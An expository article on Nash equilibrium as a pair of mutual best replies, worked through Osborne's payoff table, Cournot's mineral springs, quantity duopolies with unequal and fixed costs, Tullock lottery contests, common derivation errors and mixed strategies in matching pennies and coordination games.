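# Equilibrium as Mutual Best Response in Two-Player Games

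## What a reaction correspondence is and why equilibria are pairs of mutual best replies

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what other people do as well. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, this is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, meaning that neither player could do better by switching strategy while the other stays put. John Nash defined the concept for any number of players in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). More than a century earlier, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French economist Augustin Cournot had used the same kind of calculation to work out the sales of two competing mineral springs.

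Defining equilibrium in terms of best replies also gives a way to find equilibria, which is to work out each player's best replies to every strategy the other might play, then look for pairs in which each strategy is a best reply to the other. These pairs are exactly the equilibria.

### Best replies in a small table

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of strategies. Payoffs are numbers that represent these preferences, with higher numbers for combinations the player likes better. X is the set of player 1's strategies, and Y is the set of player 2's. A strategy pair (x, y), with x in X and y in Y, gives the players payoffs u1(x, y) and u2(x, y). Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. A strategy may be a single act, such as setting a price, or a conditional plan, such as an order to buy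 100 shares if the stock falls below $10 and otherwise none (Osborne, *Nash Equilibrium*, 2004).

The following game is also Osborne's. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column. Player 1's payoff stands first in each cell.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | **2**, **1** | 0, **1** | 0, 0 |
| T | 1, **2** | **2**, 1 | **1**, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | **1**, **2** |

A best reply to the other player's strategy is a strategy that earns the highest payoff against it. If player 2 plays L, player 1 gets 1 from T, 2 from M and 0 from B, so M is the best reply to L. The bold numbers mark the best replies. They are the highest first number in each column and the highest second number in each row.

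Against R, player 1 has two best replies, because T and B both earn 1. For this reason the general object is a rule that returns a set. The reaction correspondence R1 assigns to each y the set R1(y) of all player 1's best replies to it:

R1(y) = all x in X such that u1(x, y) ≥ u1(x′, y) for every x′ in X.

R2 does the same for player 2. In the table, R1(L) = {M}, R1(C) = {T} and R1(R) = {T, B}, while R2(T) = {L}, R2(M) = {L, C} and R2(B) = {R}. A correspondence whose sets each contain exactly one strategy is a reaction function. A set can also be empty. Suppose player 1 may name any number below 1 and receives that number as a payoff. A slightly larger number is always available, so player 1 has no best reply to any of player 2's strategies.

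The graph of R1 is the set of pairs (x, y) with x in R1(y), and the graph of R2 is the set of pairs with y in R2(x). Here the graph of R1 consists of (M, L), (T, C), (T, R) and (B, R). The graph of R2 consists of (T, L), (M, L), (M, C) and (B, R). Both graphs contain (M, L) and (B, R), the two cells with both numbers in bold.

### How much a player could gain

A pair that fails to be an equilibrium can fail narrowly or badly. The gain from deviating measures this. It is the most a player could add to the payoff by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays fixed. For player 1 at (x, y), it is the highest payoff available against y minus u1(x, y). The gain is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the player is already using a best reply. These are the gains in Osborne's game, player 1's first:

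| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| T | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| B | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

An approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies at which neither player can gain more than a small tolerance, chosen in advance, by deviating. With a tolerance of one half, only the two exact equilibria qualify. With a tolerance of 1, (T, L), (T, C) and (M, R) also qualify, and (T, C) shares no strategy with either exact equilibrium. So a pair can have small gains from deviating without being close to an equilibrium.

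The tolerance also depends on the units of the payoffs. Osborne stresses that payoffs in this basic kind of game express only an order of preference. Multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by 100 leaves that player's preferences unchanged but raises the gain at (T, C) to 100. Such rescaling never changes whether a gain is zero, so exact equilibrium needs only rankings. Approximate equilibrium needs payoffs whose size is meaningful, such as money.

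### One condition in several forms

Take any pair (x, y). By the ordinary definition it is an equilibrium when neither player gains by deviating alone:

u1(x, y) ≥ u1(x′, y) for every x′ in X, and u2(x, y) ≥ u2(x, y′) for every y′ in Y.

The inequality for player 1 holds exactly when x is in R1(y), and the inequality for player 2 holds exactly when y is in R2(x). Hence (x, y) is an equilibrium if and only if x is in R1(y) and y is in R2(x). This short step contains all the economic content. The other forms rearrange it so that different tools apply.

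A pair (x, y) lies on the graph of R1 when x is in R1(y), and on the graph of R2 when y is in R2(x). Mutual best replies are therefore the points the two graphs share. When strategies are numbers, one can draw both graphs in a plane and find where they meet.

Let R map each pair (x, y) to the set of all pairs whose first member is in R1(y) and whose second member is in R2(x). A fixed point of a set-valued map is a point that belongs to its own image. The pair (x, y) belongs to R(x, y) exactly when x is in R1(y) and y is in R2(x), so the fixed points of R are the equilibria. Mathematicians can therefore use fixed-point theorems to prove that an equilibrium exists without finding it.

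The composed map sends each strategy x of player 1 to R1(R2(x)), the set of player 1's strategies that are best replies to at least one strategy in R2(x). If (x, y) is an equilibrium, then y is in R2(x) and x is in R1(y), so x is in R1(R2(x)). Conversely, if x is in R1(R2(x)), then x is a best reply to some y in R2(x), so (x, y) is an equilibrium. A strategy x is therefore a fixed point of the composed map if and only if it is player 1's strategy in some equilibrium.

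A fixed point x of R1(R2(·)) forms an equilibrium with some strategy in R2(x), but not necessarily with every one. In Osborne's game, R2(M) = {L, C}. Player 1's best reply to L is M and the best reply to C is T, so R1(R2(M)) = {M, T}. This set contains M, so M is a fixed point, and (M, L) is an equilibrium. But (M, C) is not, because player 1 could gain 2 by switching to T. After finding a fixed point x, one still has to check each y in R2(x) against R1, unless R2(x) contains only one strategy.

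### What having only two players makes easier

With two players, R1 depends only on y and R2 only on x, so one can substitute R2 into R1 and leave x as the only unknown. In the table, this means checking three rows instead of nine cells. The composed map sends T only to M, so T is not part of any equilibrium. It sends M to M or T, and B to T or B, so M and B are each part of an equilibrium. One can also eliminate player 1 and search over Y instead, if Y is smaller or simpler than X.

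The substitution no longer works with three players. Player 2's best reply depends on x and on player 3's strategy z, and player 3's depends on x and y, so fixing x does not determine their replies. One would first have to solve the remaining game between players 2 and 3, which may have several equilibria.

The composed map also shows when a game has no equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein, in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), describe a children's game in which each player holds up some fingers. Player 1 wins if the sum is odd and player 2 wins if it is even. Player 2's best reply to an odd number is odd, and player 1's best reply to that is even. So the composed map sends odd to even and, by the same reasoning, even to odd. It has no fixed point, so the game has no equilibrium unless the players may randomise.

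### Cournot's two springs

Cournot had none of this vocabulary, but he had the crossing curves. He imagined two proprietors whose springs yield water of identical quality for the same market. Buyers pay a single price, f(D1 + D2), where D1 and D2 are the quantities from the two springs. He left production costs out at the start, so the proprietors' incomes are D1 × f(D1 + D2) and D2 × f(D1 + D2). Each proprietor seeks the largest income, and Cournot insisted that they do so independently. Proprietor 1 has no direct influence on D2 and can only choose the best D1 once D2 is in place. Setting the derivative of each income to zero, with the rival's quantity held fixed, gives his two equations:

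f(D1 + D2) + D1 f′(D1 + D2) = 0

f(D1 + D2) + D2 f′(D1 + D2) = 0

Here f′ is the rate at which the price changes as total output grows. The upper equation gives proprietor 1's best output for each D2, and the lower one gives proprietor 2's best output for each D1. Plotted with D1 and D2 on the axes, the equations trace two reaction functions, and Cournot placed the equilibrium where they intersect.

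Streb, in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium* (2015), works through a linear case in which the price is 8 minus total output. The best-reply equations become D1 = 4 − D2/2 and D2 = 4 − D1/2, and they meet where each spring sells 8/3. Substituting one into the other gives a composed map that sends an output x of proprietor 1 to 2 + x/4. Streb plots this map against the diagonal, where each output is sent to itself, and the two lines cross once, at 8/3.

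Cournot described the producers reaching the intersection by reacting to each other in turn. Suppose proprietor 1 begins at 4, the output a monopolist would choose. Proprietor 2's best reply is 2, proprietor 1's best reply to 2 is 3, proprietor 2's best reply to 3 is 2.5, and the next two replies are 2.75 and 2.625. Each output is on the opposite side of 8/3 from the previous one and half as far away. Cournot claimed that the equilibrium is stable in general, because a producer who leaves it by mistake returns to it through reactions "constantly declining in amplitude".

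Cournot saw that the same steps would lead away from the intersection if the curves crossed the other way round. He excluded that case by comparing the ends of the curves where D1 is zero. On proprietor 1's curve, D2 must then be large enough to bring the price down to zero, since otherwise proprietor 1 would do better by selling something. On proprietor 2's curve, D2 is a monopolist's output, which is smaller. In the numerical case the two values are 8 and 4. The argument is sound if the curves cross once. If they cross three times, the ends can lie as Cournot required even though the steps lead away from the middle crossing, so the modern test uses the slopes at the crossing itself.

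The same chapter contains an example of an equilibrium that is not best for the players. If the two proprietors agreed to sell 2 each, the price would be 4 and each would earn 8, compared with about 7.1 at the equilibrium. But 2 is not a best reply to 2, because a proprietor who sells 3 instead earns 9. Cournot explained that either producer could change output "with a temporary benefit", that the other would then react, and that the reactions would carry both further from the joint optimum. Only "a formal engagement" could hold them there. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, though both might gain by changing together.

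### Nash's self-countering pair

In his 1950 note, Nash considers games with any number of players, each of whom has finitely many pure strategies and can mix them with probabilities. He treats a list of strategies, one per player, as a point. One list *counters* another if each player's strategy in the first list gives that player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself, or in Nash's words a "self-countering n-tuple."

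With two players, a pair counters (x, y) exactly when its first member is in R1(y) and its second is in R2(x). The joint map R takes (x, y) to the set of pairs that counter it, and a self-countering pair is a fixed point of R. This form let Nash apply a fixed-point theorem and prove in a few lines that every such game has an equilibrium. The form that most textbooks now print came a year later. Giocoli points out in *Nash Equilibrium* (2004) that Nash dropped countering in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) and instead required each player's strategy to maximise that player's payoff while the others' strategies stay fixed. The 1951 paper also contains a formula that Rasmusen (2001), in notes on the paper, describes as the larger of zero and the player's gain from switching to a particular strategy.

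The 1950 note ends by observing that in a two-person zero-sum game, where one player wins what the other loses, a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. This need not hold in other games, and Osborne's table shows why differing payoffs are awkward. At (M, L) player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and at (B, R) player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. Both pairs are mutual best replies, but player 1 prefers the first and player 2 the second, and the mutual-best-reply condition gives no basis for choosing between them.

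### How much of this Cournot already had

Many economists speak of the "Cournot-Nash equilibrium". Myerson, in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (1999), considers the label very misleading. He credits Cournot with the first clear application of the idea in a precise mathematical model, but argues that applying a method once is not the same as formulating it generally. Streb replies that Cournot and Nash used the same solution concept and that Cournot deserves part of the credit, though he thinks Nash likely never read him.

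Cournot's 1838 text supports something in between. He applied the method first to springs, whose owners choose quantities, and then to two monopolists who choose prices, one selling copper and the other zinc to makers of brass. He remarked that he was using the same reasoning in the second case, but he did not ask what the method was or what other problems it might solve. Neither application falls strictly under Nash's theorem, which covers games with finitely many pure strategies, because outputs and prices can vary continuously.

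Historians also disagree about what Cournot's producers choose. Magnan de Bornier, in *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* (1992), denies that they choose quantities. Cournot's monopolist sets a price, and by Magnan de Bornier's count only one of the forty sections on price theory is written as if sellers chose quantities. He accepts, however, that each seller takes the rival's *quantity* as given. Once that quantity is fixed, choosing a price and choosing one's own output are the same decision, so the reaction functions are identical under either reading.

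The harder disagreement is about the adjustment steps. For Giocoli, Cournot's theory was one of short-sighted adjustment, and the static reading dates from 1959, when the economist Martin Shubik recast it to give Nash's concept a respectable predecessor. Leonard, in *Reading Cournot, Reading Nash* (1994), also stresses how interpretations of both men shifted. Daughety, in *Cournot Competition* (2019), defines a Cournot equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in quantities and admits to "reversing history" in doing so. Streb counters by quoting the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who was already reporting in 1953 that others had noticed the match between Nash's solution and Cournot's mineral springs example. Streb also argues that a bad account of how anyone reaches the equilibrium does not undermine a good account of which pair it is.

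Streb is right on the logic. Nothing in the proof of equivalence involves time or adjustment, and Osborne and Rubinstein state that the concept does not specify how players arrive at an equilibrium. But Cournot's critics had a legitimate objection. Once proprietor 1 knows that proprietor 2's output responds to his own, it seems irrational for him to treat that output as fixed. Myerson finds the answer in John von Neumann's 1928 work, which defined a strategy as a complete plan covering every circumstance. If proprietor 2 can react next year to this year's sales, then the reaction is part of proprietor 2's strategy, and the players still choose their strategies independently. This repairs the definition but requires a larger game than the one Cournot solved. It does not repair his account of how the proprietors adjust step by step. When proprietor 2 responds to an output of 4 by producing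 2, he assumes that proprietor 1 will stay at 4, but proprietor 1 moves to 3. The same kind of error occurs at every later step, and both proprietors are right about each other only when each produces 8/3.

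## Deriving the best replies and finding where they meet when choices are quantities

Cournot's springs were an easy case. They cost nothing to run, and both proprietors sold water at the only point where the curves met. Costs, start-up expenses and all-or-nothing prizes complicate the calculation. Someone who only sets two derivatives to zero can then find pairs that are not equilibria and miss pairs that are. A fuller procedure avoids both mistakes:

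1. Fix the other player's choice y and write player 1's payoff as a function of x alone. Note any range of x where the formula changes.
2. Find each x at which the derivative is zero (the first-order condition), and check that the second derivative is negative there. If it is negative over the whole range of x, the peak is the highest point of the range. Otherwise it may only be higher than its neighbours.
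3. Compare the payoff at the peak with the payoffs at the ends of the range, above all at x = 0, and at any point where the payoff jumps.
4. Keep every x that ties for the highest payoff, and record each y to which there is no best reply.
5. Do the same for player 2. Then intersect the two graphs, or substitute one reply into the other and look for fixed points. If the replies have several pieces, solve each combination of pieces separately and discard solutions that fall outside their own piece.

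### The standard duopoly

Two firms make the same product and choose outputs q1 and q2 without seeing each other's choice. The price is 120 minus total output, or zero if total output exceeds 120, and each unit costs 30 to make. These are the numbers that Osborne uses in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*. While the price is positive, firm 1's profit is

q1(120 − q1 − q2) − 30q1 = q1(90 − q1 − q2).

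With q2 fixed, the derivative of profit with respect to q1 is 90 − 2q1 − q2, which is zero at q1 = (90 − q2)/2. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so profit is highest there. Osborne (2017) uses a shortcut in *Solutions to problems for Tutorial 2* that needs no calculus. Profit is a quadratic in q1 that equals zero at q1 = 0 and at q1 = 90 − q2, so its peak lies halfway between them.

If q2 is above 90, the formula gives a negative output. Sun (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Game Theory*, treats that range separately. Once firm 2 produces 90 or more, any output from firm 1 pushes the price below 30 and loses money, so firm 1's best reply is zero:

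R1(q2) = (90 − q2)/2 if q2 < 90, and 0 if q2 ≥ 90.

Firm 2 has the same costs, so R2 has the same form. For q1 below 90, substitution gives R1(R2(q1)) = 22.5 + q1/4, whose only fixed point is 30. For q1 of 90 or more, firm 2 produces nothing and firm 1's best reply is 45, so there is no equilibrium in this range. The only equilibrium is (30, 30), where the price is 60 and each firm earns 900.

A monopolist with the same costs would produce 45 and charge 75, while competition among many firms would bring output to 90 and the price down to 30. The duopoly's total output of 60 lies between the two. The two firms together earn 1,800, less than the monopolist's 2,025.

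### Unequal costs and a firm that stays out

Suppose firm 2's unit cost rises to 48. Firm 1's profit does not depend on firm 2's costs, so R1 stays the same. R2 becomes (72 − q1)/2 for q1 below 72, and zero otherwise. Substituting R2 into R1 gives q1 = 27 + q1/4, so the equilibrium is (36, 18) and the price is 66. Firm 1 earns 1,296 and firm 2 earns 324. Firm 1 produces 6 more units than before, although its own costs have not changed, because firm 2 now produces less.

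Now let firm 2's unit cost rise to 80. The same steps give R2(q1) = (40 − q1)/2, and the two equations have the solution q1 = 46.7 and q2 = −3.3. Firm 2 cannot produce a negative amount, so the correct R2 is zero whenever q1 is 40 or more. Firm 1's best reply to zero is 45, and firm 2's best reply to 45 is zero, so the equilibrium is (45, 0). Changing −3.3 to zero and keeping 46.7 for firm 1 would give the wrong answer, because 46.7 is a best reply to −3.3 and not to zero.

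Sun gives the general condition. If the price is a minus total output and the unit costs are c1 and c2, with firm 1 the cheaper producer, firm 2 stays out when 2c2 > a + c1. In this example, firm 2 stays out when its unit cost is above 75, the price firm 1 would charge as a monopolist. In general, firm 2 stays out exactly when it would lose money selling at the monopoly price.

### A fixed cost and three equilibria

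Return to unit costs of 30 for both firms, and add a fixed cost of 800 that a firm pays only if it produces. The fixed cost does not affect the derivative, so the best *positive* output is still (90 − q2)/2. But the firm now has to compare the profit from that output with the zero it would earn by staying out. The profit is ((90 − q2)/2)² − 800, which is positive only if q2 is below about 33.4. Hence

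R1(q2) = {(90 − q2)/2} if q2 < 33.4, {0, 28.3} if q2 = 33.4, and {0} if q2 > 33.4.

When q2 rises above 33.4, firm 1's best output drops from 28.3 to zero. Osborne explains such jumps by average cost. A firm with a U-shaped average cost curve does best to produce near its efficient scale or not at all, because outputs in between cost too much per unit. A fixed cost has a similar effect, and with these numbers 10 units cost 110 each while 30 cost about 57.

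Each combination of pieces needs its own check:

- If both firms produce, the equations give (30, 30). Both outputs are below 33.4, so this is an equilibrium, and each firm earns 100.
- If only firm 1 produces, it chooses 45. Firm 2's best positive output against 45 is 22.5, which would lose about 294 after the fixed cost, so firm 2 stays out. The pair (45, 0) is an equilibrium in which firm 1 earns 1,225.
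- By the same argument, (0, 45) is an equilibrium.
- If neither produces, each would rather produce 45, so (0, 0) is not an equilibrium.
- At the tie, 33.4 would have to be firm 2's best reply to 0 or to 28.3. Those replies are 45 and 30.9, so the tie adds nothing.

The fixed cost determines how many equilibria there are. Below 506.25, a second firm could enter profitably against a rival producing 45, so only (30, 30) remains. Between 900 and 2,025, two producing firms would both lose money, so only (45, 0) and (0, 45) remain. Above 2,025, even a monopolist would stay out. This game always has an equilibrium despite the jumps in the best replies, because every two-player game in which each player's best reply falls as the other's strategy rises has at least one.

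### The lottery contest

Best replies do not always fall. In a lottery contest, a model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, two players spend money or effort to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of the total spending. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the example of two political parties that spend on advertising to win office and value office differently. Suppose winning is worth 100 to player 1 and 50 to player 2. If they spend x and y, their expected payoffs are

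u1 = 100x/(x + y) − x and u2 = 50y/(x + y) − y.

If both spend nothing, each wins with probability one half.

Take any y above zero. The derivative of u1 with respect to x is 100y/(x + y)² − 1, and the second derivative is negative for every x. The derivative is zero when (x + y)² = 100y, which gives x = 10√y − y. This is positive only if y is below 100. Player 2's condition is (x + y)² = 50x, by the same steps. Therefore

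R1(y) = 10√y − y if 0 < y < 100, and 0 if y ≥ 100;

R2(x) = √(50x) − x if 0 < x < 50, and 0 if x ≥ 50.

At an equilibrium with positive efforts both conditions hold, so 100y = 50x and x = 2y. Substituting this into (x + y)² = 100y gives y = 11.1 and x = 22.2. Player 1 wins with probability two thirds and has an expected payoff of 44.4, while player 2's expected payoff is 5.6. Sun solves a version in which the prize is worth V to both players but a unit of effort costs them c1 and c2. The equilibrium efforts are then Vc2/(c1 + c2)² for player 1 and Vc1/(c1 + c2)² for player 2. Setting V = 1, c1 = 1/100 and c2 = 1/50 also gives 22.2 and 11.1, because dividing a player's payoff by that player's value for the prize does not change which effort is best.

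These formulas exclude y = 0 because player 1 has no best reply to it, as Ghosh (2023) shows in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*. If player 2 spends nothing, player 1 wins for certain with any positive x and gets 100 − x. No positive x is a best reply, since spending half as much is always better. Spending nothing gives only 50, so zero is not a best reply either, and R1(0) is empty. Without this restriction, the curves 10√y − y and √(50x) − x cross at the origin as well as at (22.2, 11.1), but the origin is not an equilibrium. Because the empty set would halt a process in which players reply to each other in turn, Ghosh assumes that a player answers zero with some small fixed effort.

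R1 rises to a peak of 25 at y = 25, then falls to zero at y = 100. This hump arises because the return on a little more x changes with y at the rate 100(x − y)/(x + y)³, which is positive when player 1 spends more than player 2 and negative when player 1 spends less. In 1987 the economist Avinash Dixit described this pattern, in which the favourite's best effort rises with the rival's effort and the underdog's falls. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, traces the hump to this pattern and proves that it holds in any two-player contest in a broad family, as long as luck affects both players' performance in the same way.

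The shape of the best-reply curves determines how the equilibrium moves when a prize changes. At (22.2, 11.1), player 1 is on the rising part of R1 and player 2 is on the falling part of R2. If player 2's prize rises from 50 to 100, both spend more, and the equilibrium becomes (25, 25). If player 1's prize rises from 100 to 200 instead, player 1 spends 32 and player 2 cuts spending to 8.

Not every contest produces a hump-shaped reaction curve. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, replace the ratio x/(x + y) with a polynomial for which the marginal return on x changes with y at the rate 2a(x − y). When a > 0, the underdog still becomes discouraged as the favourite spends more. When a < 0, the reaction curve instead falls until the efforts are equal and then rises. They suggest that this describes patent races in which the leader's discoveries leak to the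 follower.

### Errors in the derivation and how they show

Relying on the first-order conditions alone once led to an error in a laboratory experiment. Tullock also considered contests in which player 1 wins with probability xᵏ/(xᵏ + yᵏ). If both players value the prize equally, the first-order conditions have a symmetric solution in which each spends k/4 of the prize. For k = 3 and a prize of 100, each spends 75, and the second derivative there is negative, so 75 is a local maximum of each player's payoff when the other spends 75. But a player who spends 75 for an even chance of winning 100 expects to lose 25 and would do better to spend nothing.

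In 1989 Millner and Pratt tested this supposed equilibrium with a prize of $8, so they expected each player to spend $6. The players spent $3.34 on average, and the data overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, showed that spending $6 each was not an equilibrium. With k = 3 the game has no symmetric equilibrium unless the players randomise, and in no equilibrium do the two players together spend more than the prize on average. A supposed equilibrium must be wrong if a player expects to lose money in it but could have stayed out at no cost.

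With two players, comparing each payoff with the payoff at zero is quick. But *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that in large contests, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomising exists is NP-complete if enough contestants have exponents above 1 and up to 2. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Assuming symmetry can give a wrong answer or miss equilibria. In the standard duopoly, writing q for both outputs *before* differentiating means maximising q(90 − 2q). This gives 22.5 per firm, half the monopoly output, because the calculation lets one firm change both outputs at once. Setting q1 = q2 *after* differentiating is legitimate, but it finds only symmetric equilibria, so it misses (45, 0) and (0, 45) in the fixed-cost game. Identical players can therefore make different choices in equilibrium,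 but in a lottery contest with equal prizes they must choose the same amount, because the two first-order conditions then have equal right-hand sides and force x = y. Corchón proves this for a wider class of contests.

If the players differ, assuming they choose equal quantities produces a contradiction. With unit costs of 30 and 48, firm 1's condition then gives a quantity of 30 and firm 2's gives 24.

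Keeping only one strategy from a set of best replies can miss equilibria. Sun works through a game in which two players each name a share of a dollar. They receive what they named if the shares add up to at most 1, and nothing otherwise. The best reply to any share s below 1 is 1 − s. If the other player demands the whole dollar, every share earns zero, so every share from 0 to 1 is a best reply. The equilibria are all pairs that add up to exactly 1, and (1, 1), where both get nothing. Extending the formula 1 − s to s = 1 keeps only the reply 0 and so misses (1, 1).

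The same error, keeping only one best reply when there are several, can make the only equilibrium disappear. Suppose the two firms of the standard duopoly choose prices instead of quantities, and all buyers go to the cheaper firm, splitting equally if the prices match. Firm 1's best reply to a price above 75 is 75. It has no best reply to a price above 30 and up to 75, because it wants to undercut by as little as possible and no smallest amount exists. Every price of 30 or more is a best reply to a price of 30, because all of them earn zero. The only equilibrium is (30, 30). If someone keeps only one reply to 30, such as 120, the best-reply graphs no longer meet. Osborne shows that the equilibria also depend on which prices are allowed. If firms must price in whole cents, both charging one cent above cost is also an equilibrium.

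### Checking a pair by the gains from deviating

One can make a last check without reaction curves by calculating from the payoffs the most each player could gain by deviating alone from the candidate pair. Both gains must be zero for the pair to be an equilibrium.

In the standard duopoly, if q2 is 30, firm 1's profit is q1(60 − q1), which equals 900 − (q1 − 30)². This is highest, at 900, when q1 is 30. The same calculation shows that firm 2's best reply to 30 is also 30.

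In the lottery contest, if y is fixed at 11.1 and s = x + y is total effort, player 1's payoff is 100 + y − (s + 100y/s). The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the term in brackets is at least 2√(100y) = 66.7, and the payoff is at most 44.4. Player 1 reaches this maximum by choosing x = 22.2. The same inequality shows that player 2 cannot earn more than 5.6 when x is fixed at 22.2.

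Pairs that come from faulty derivations fail the check:

| Error | Game | False pair | Gain for 1 | Gain for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a negative output with zero and keeping the other output | Duopoly, firm 2's unit cost 80 | (46.7, 0) | 2.8 | 0 |
| Forgetting that a firm can produce nothing | Duopoly, fixed cost 1,000 | (30, 30) | 100 | 100 |
| Setting the outputs equal before differentiating | Standard duopoly | (22.5, 22.5) | 126.6 | 126.6 |
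| Using first-order conditions alone | Contest with k = 3, both prizes 100 | (75, 75) | 25 | 25 |
| Using a reply formula outside its range | Lottery contest, prizes 100 and 50 | (0, 0) | 50 | 25 |

In the last row, the players can get as close as they like to gains of 50 and 25 but cannot reach them, because there is no smallest positive effort. The gain of 2.8 in the top row is tiny compared with firm 1's profit of about 2,022, so a numerical check with a loose tolerance would accept that pair as an equilibrium.

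The search for a better strategy has to cover the whole range. At (75, 75) every small change in effort lowers a player's payoff, so a program that tries only nearby efforts will wrongly report an equilibrium. A player can gain only by cutting effort a lot, for example to zero. The check also cannot find equilibria that the derivation missed. In the game with a fixed cost of 800, (30, 30) passes for both players, but that calculation does not show that (45, 0) and (0, 45) are also equilibria.

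## Solving games with finitely many actions

Calculus works when choices vary smoothly, but many games give each player a short list of actions. The best replies can then cycle without ever reaching a pair of actions that are best replies to each other, as they did in the finger game with odd and even numbers. Letting the players randomise solves this. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. Playing one action for certain also counts as a mixed strategy. From here on, x and y are mixed strategies, and each player wants the highest expected payoff. Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and does not show how to find one.

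### When a mixed strategy is a best reply

A mixed strategy is a best reply if and only if every action in its support is a best reply. With this best-response condition, we don't need to compare x with every mixed strategy one by one. That would be impossible, because even a player with two actions has infinitely many mixed strategies.

The proof that von Stengel (2021) gives in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* needs one line of algebra. Fix y, write u1(i, y) for player 1's expected payoff from action i, and let m be the highest of these payoffs. If x puts probability xᵢ on action i, then

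u1(x, y) = Σ xᵢ u1(i, y) = m − Σ xᵢ (m − u1(i, y)).

No term in the last sum is negative, so no mixed strategy earns more than m. The strategy x earns exactly m when every term is zero, that is, when each action with xᵢ > 0 earns m by itself. The same proof works for player 2.

So randomising never earns more against a given y than the best single action does, and a player who randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent among all the actions in the support. The last sum is player 1's gain from deviating. This gain can be small even if the strategy includes a terrible action, as long as the player rarely uses it. Putting 1% probability on an action that earns 50 less than the best one lowers the expected payoff by only 0.5. For this reason, some researchers use a stricter approximate equilibrium, called well-supported, in which every action in the support earns within the tolerance of the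 best.

### Two games drawn in the unit square

In matching pennies, each player shows a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x be the probability that player 1 shows heads and y the probability that player 2 does. Heads earns player 1 an expected 2y − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2y, so

R1(y) = {0} if y < 1/2, the whole interval [0, 1] if y = 1/2, and {1} if y > 1/2.

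Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so R2(x) is {1} if x < 1/2, [0, 1] if x = 1/2, and {0} if x > 1/2.

In the coordination game, both players get 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Let x and y now be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose the first action. Player 1 expects 2y from the first action and 1 − y from the second, so player 1's best reply is x = 0 when y < 1/3, any x when y = 1/3, and x = 1 when y > 1/3. Player 2's best replies to x follow the same rule.

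In these drawings, x runs from left to right and y from bottom to top. The digit 1 marks the graph of R1, the digit 2 marks the graph of R2, and a star marks a point on both.

```
      Matching pennies

  1   2 2 2 2 . . 1
      . . . 2 . . 1
      . . . 2 . . 1
1/2   1 1 1 * 1 1 1
      1 . . 2 . . .
      1 . . 2 . . .
  0   1 . . 2 2 2 2
      0    1/2    1

      Coordination game

  1   . . 2 2 2 2 *
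      . . 2 . . . 1
      . . 2 . . . 1
      . . 2 . . . 1
1/3   1 1 * 1 1 1 1
      1 . 2 . . . .
  0   * 2 2 . . . .
      0  1/3      1
```

Matching pennies has one equilibrium, at (1/2, 1/2). The coordination game has three, at (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1). The mixed equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 2/3, less than either of the others.

In the mixed equilibrium, the players put less weight on the better action because each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent. Suppose player 1's payoff when both choose the first action rose from 2 to 4. In the new mixed equilibrium, player 1 would still choose that action with probability 1/3, and player 2 would choose it with probability 1/5. Experiments are needed to find out whether people mix in such proportions.

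In matching pennies, as in Osborne's table, the fixed point of the composed map forms an equilibrium with only one of player 2's best replies to it. If x is above 1/2, player 2 replies with y = 0, and player 1's reply to that is x = 0. If x is below 1/2, the same steps lead to x = 1. Only x = 1/2 is a fixed point, because R2(1/2) contains every y, and the best replies to all these y together cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. The equilibrium also requires y = 1/2. Against y = 0.6, for example, player 1 would gain 0.2 by switching to heads for certain. Player 2 earns zero from every y when x = 1/2 and so has no reason to prefer 1/2 to 0.6. The value y = 1/2 comes from the condition that player 1 be indifferent between heads and tails.

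### Why equilibria are interchangeable in zero-sum games

When a game has several equilibria, one player may aim at one of them and the other player at another. In a zero-sum game this does no harm. Let u be player 1's payoff, which player 2 wants to make as low as possible, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

The inequality u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) holds because x is a best reply to y, and u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) holds because y′ is a best reply to x′. The other two hold for the same reasons with the pairs exchanged. The chain begins and ends with u(x, y), so all four payoffs are equal, as Nash had observed. Hence x′ does as well against y as x does, and y does as well against x′ as y′ does, so (x′, y) is also an equilibrium. By the same argument, so is (x, y′).

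Player 1 can thus solve for x without guessing which y player 2 will choose. The task is to find the x with the highest guaranteed payoff v, where x must earn at least v against each of player 2's actions. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. In matching pennies, the constraints are 2x − 1 ≥ v and 1 − 2x ≥ v, and the highest possible v is 0, at x = 1/2.

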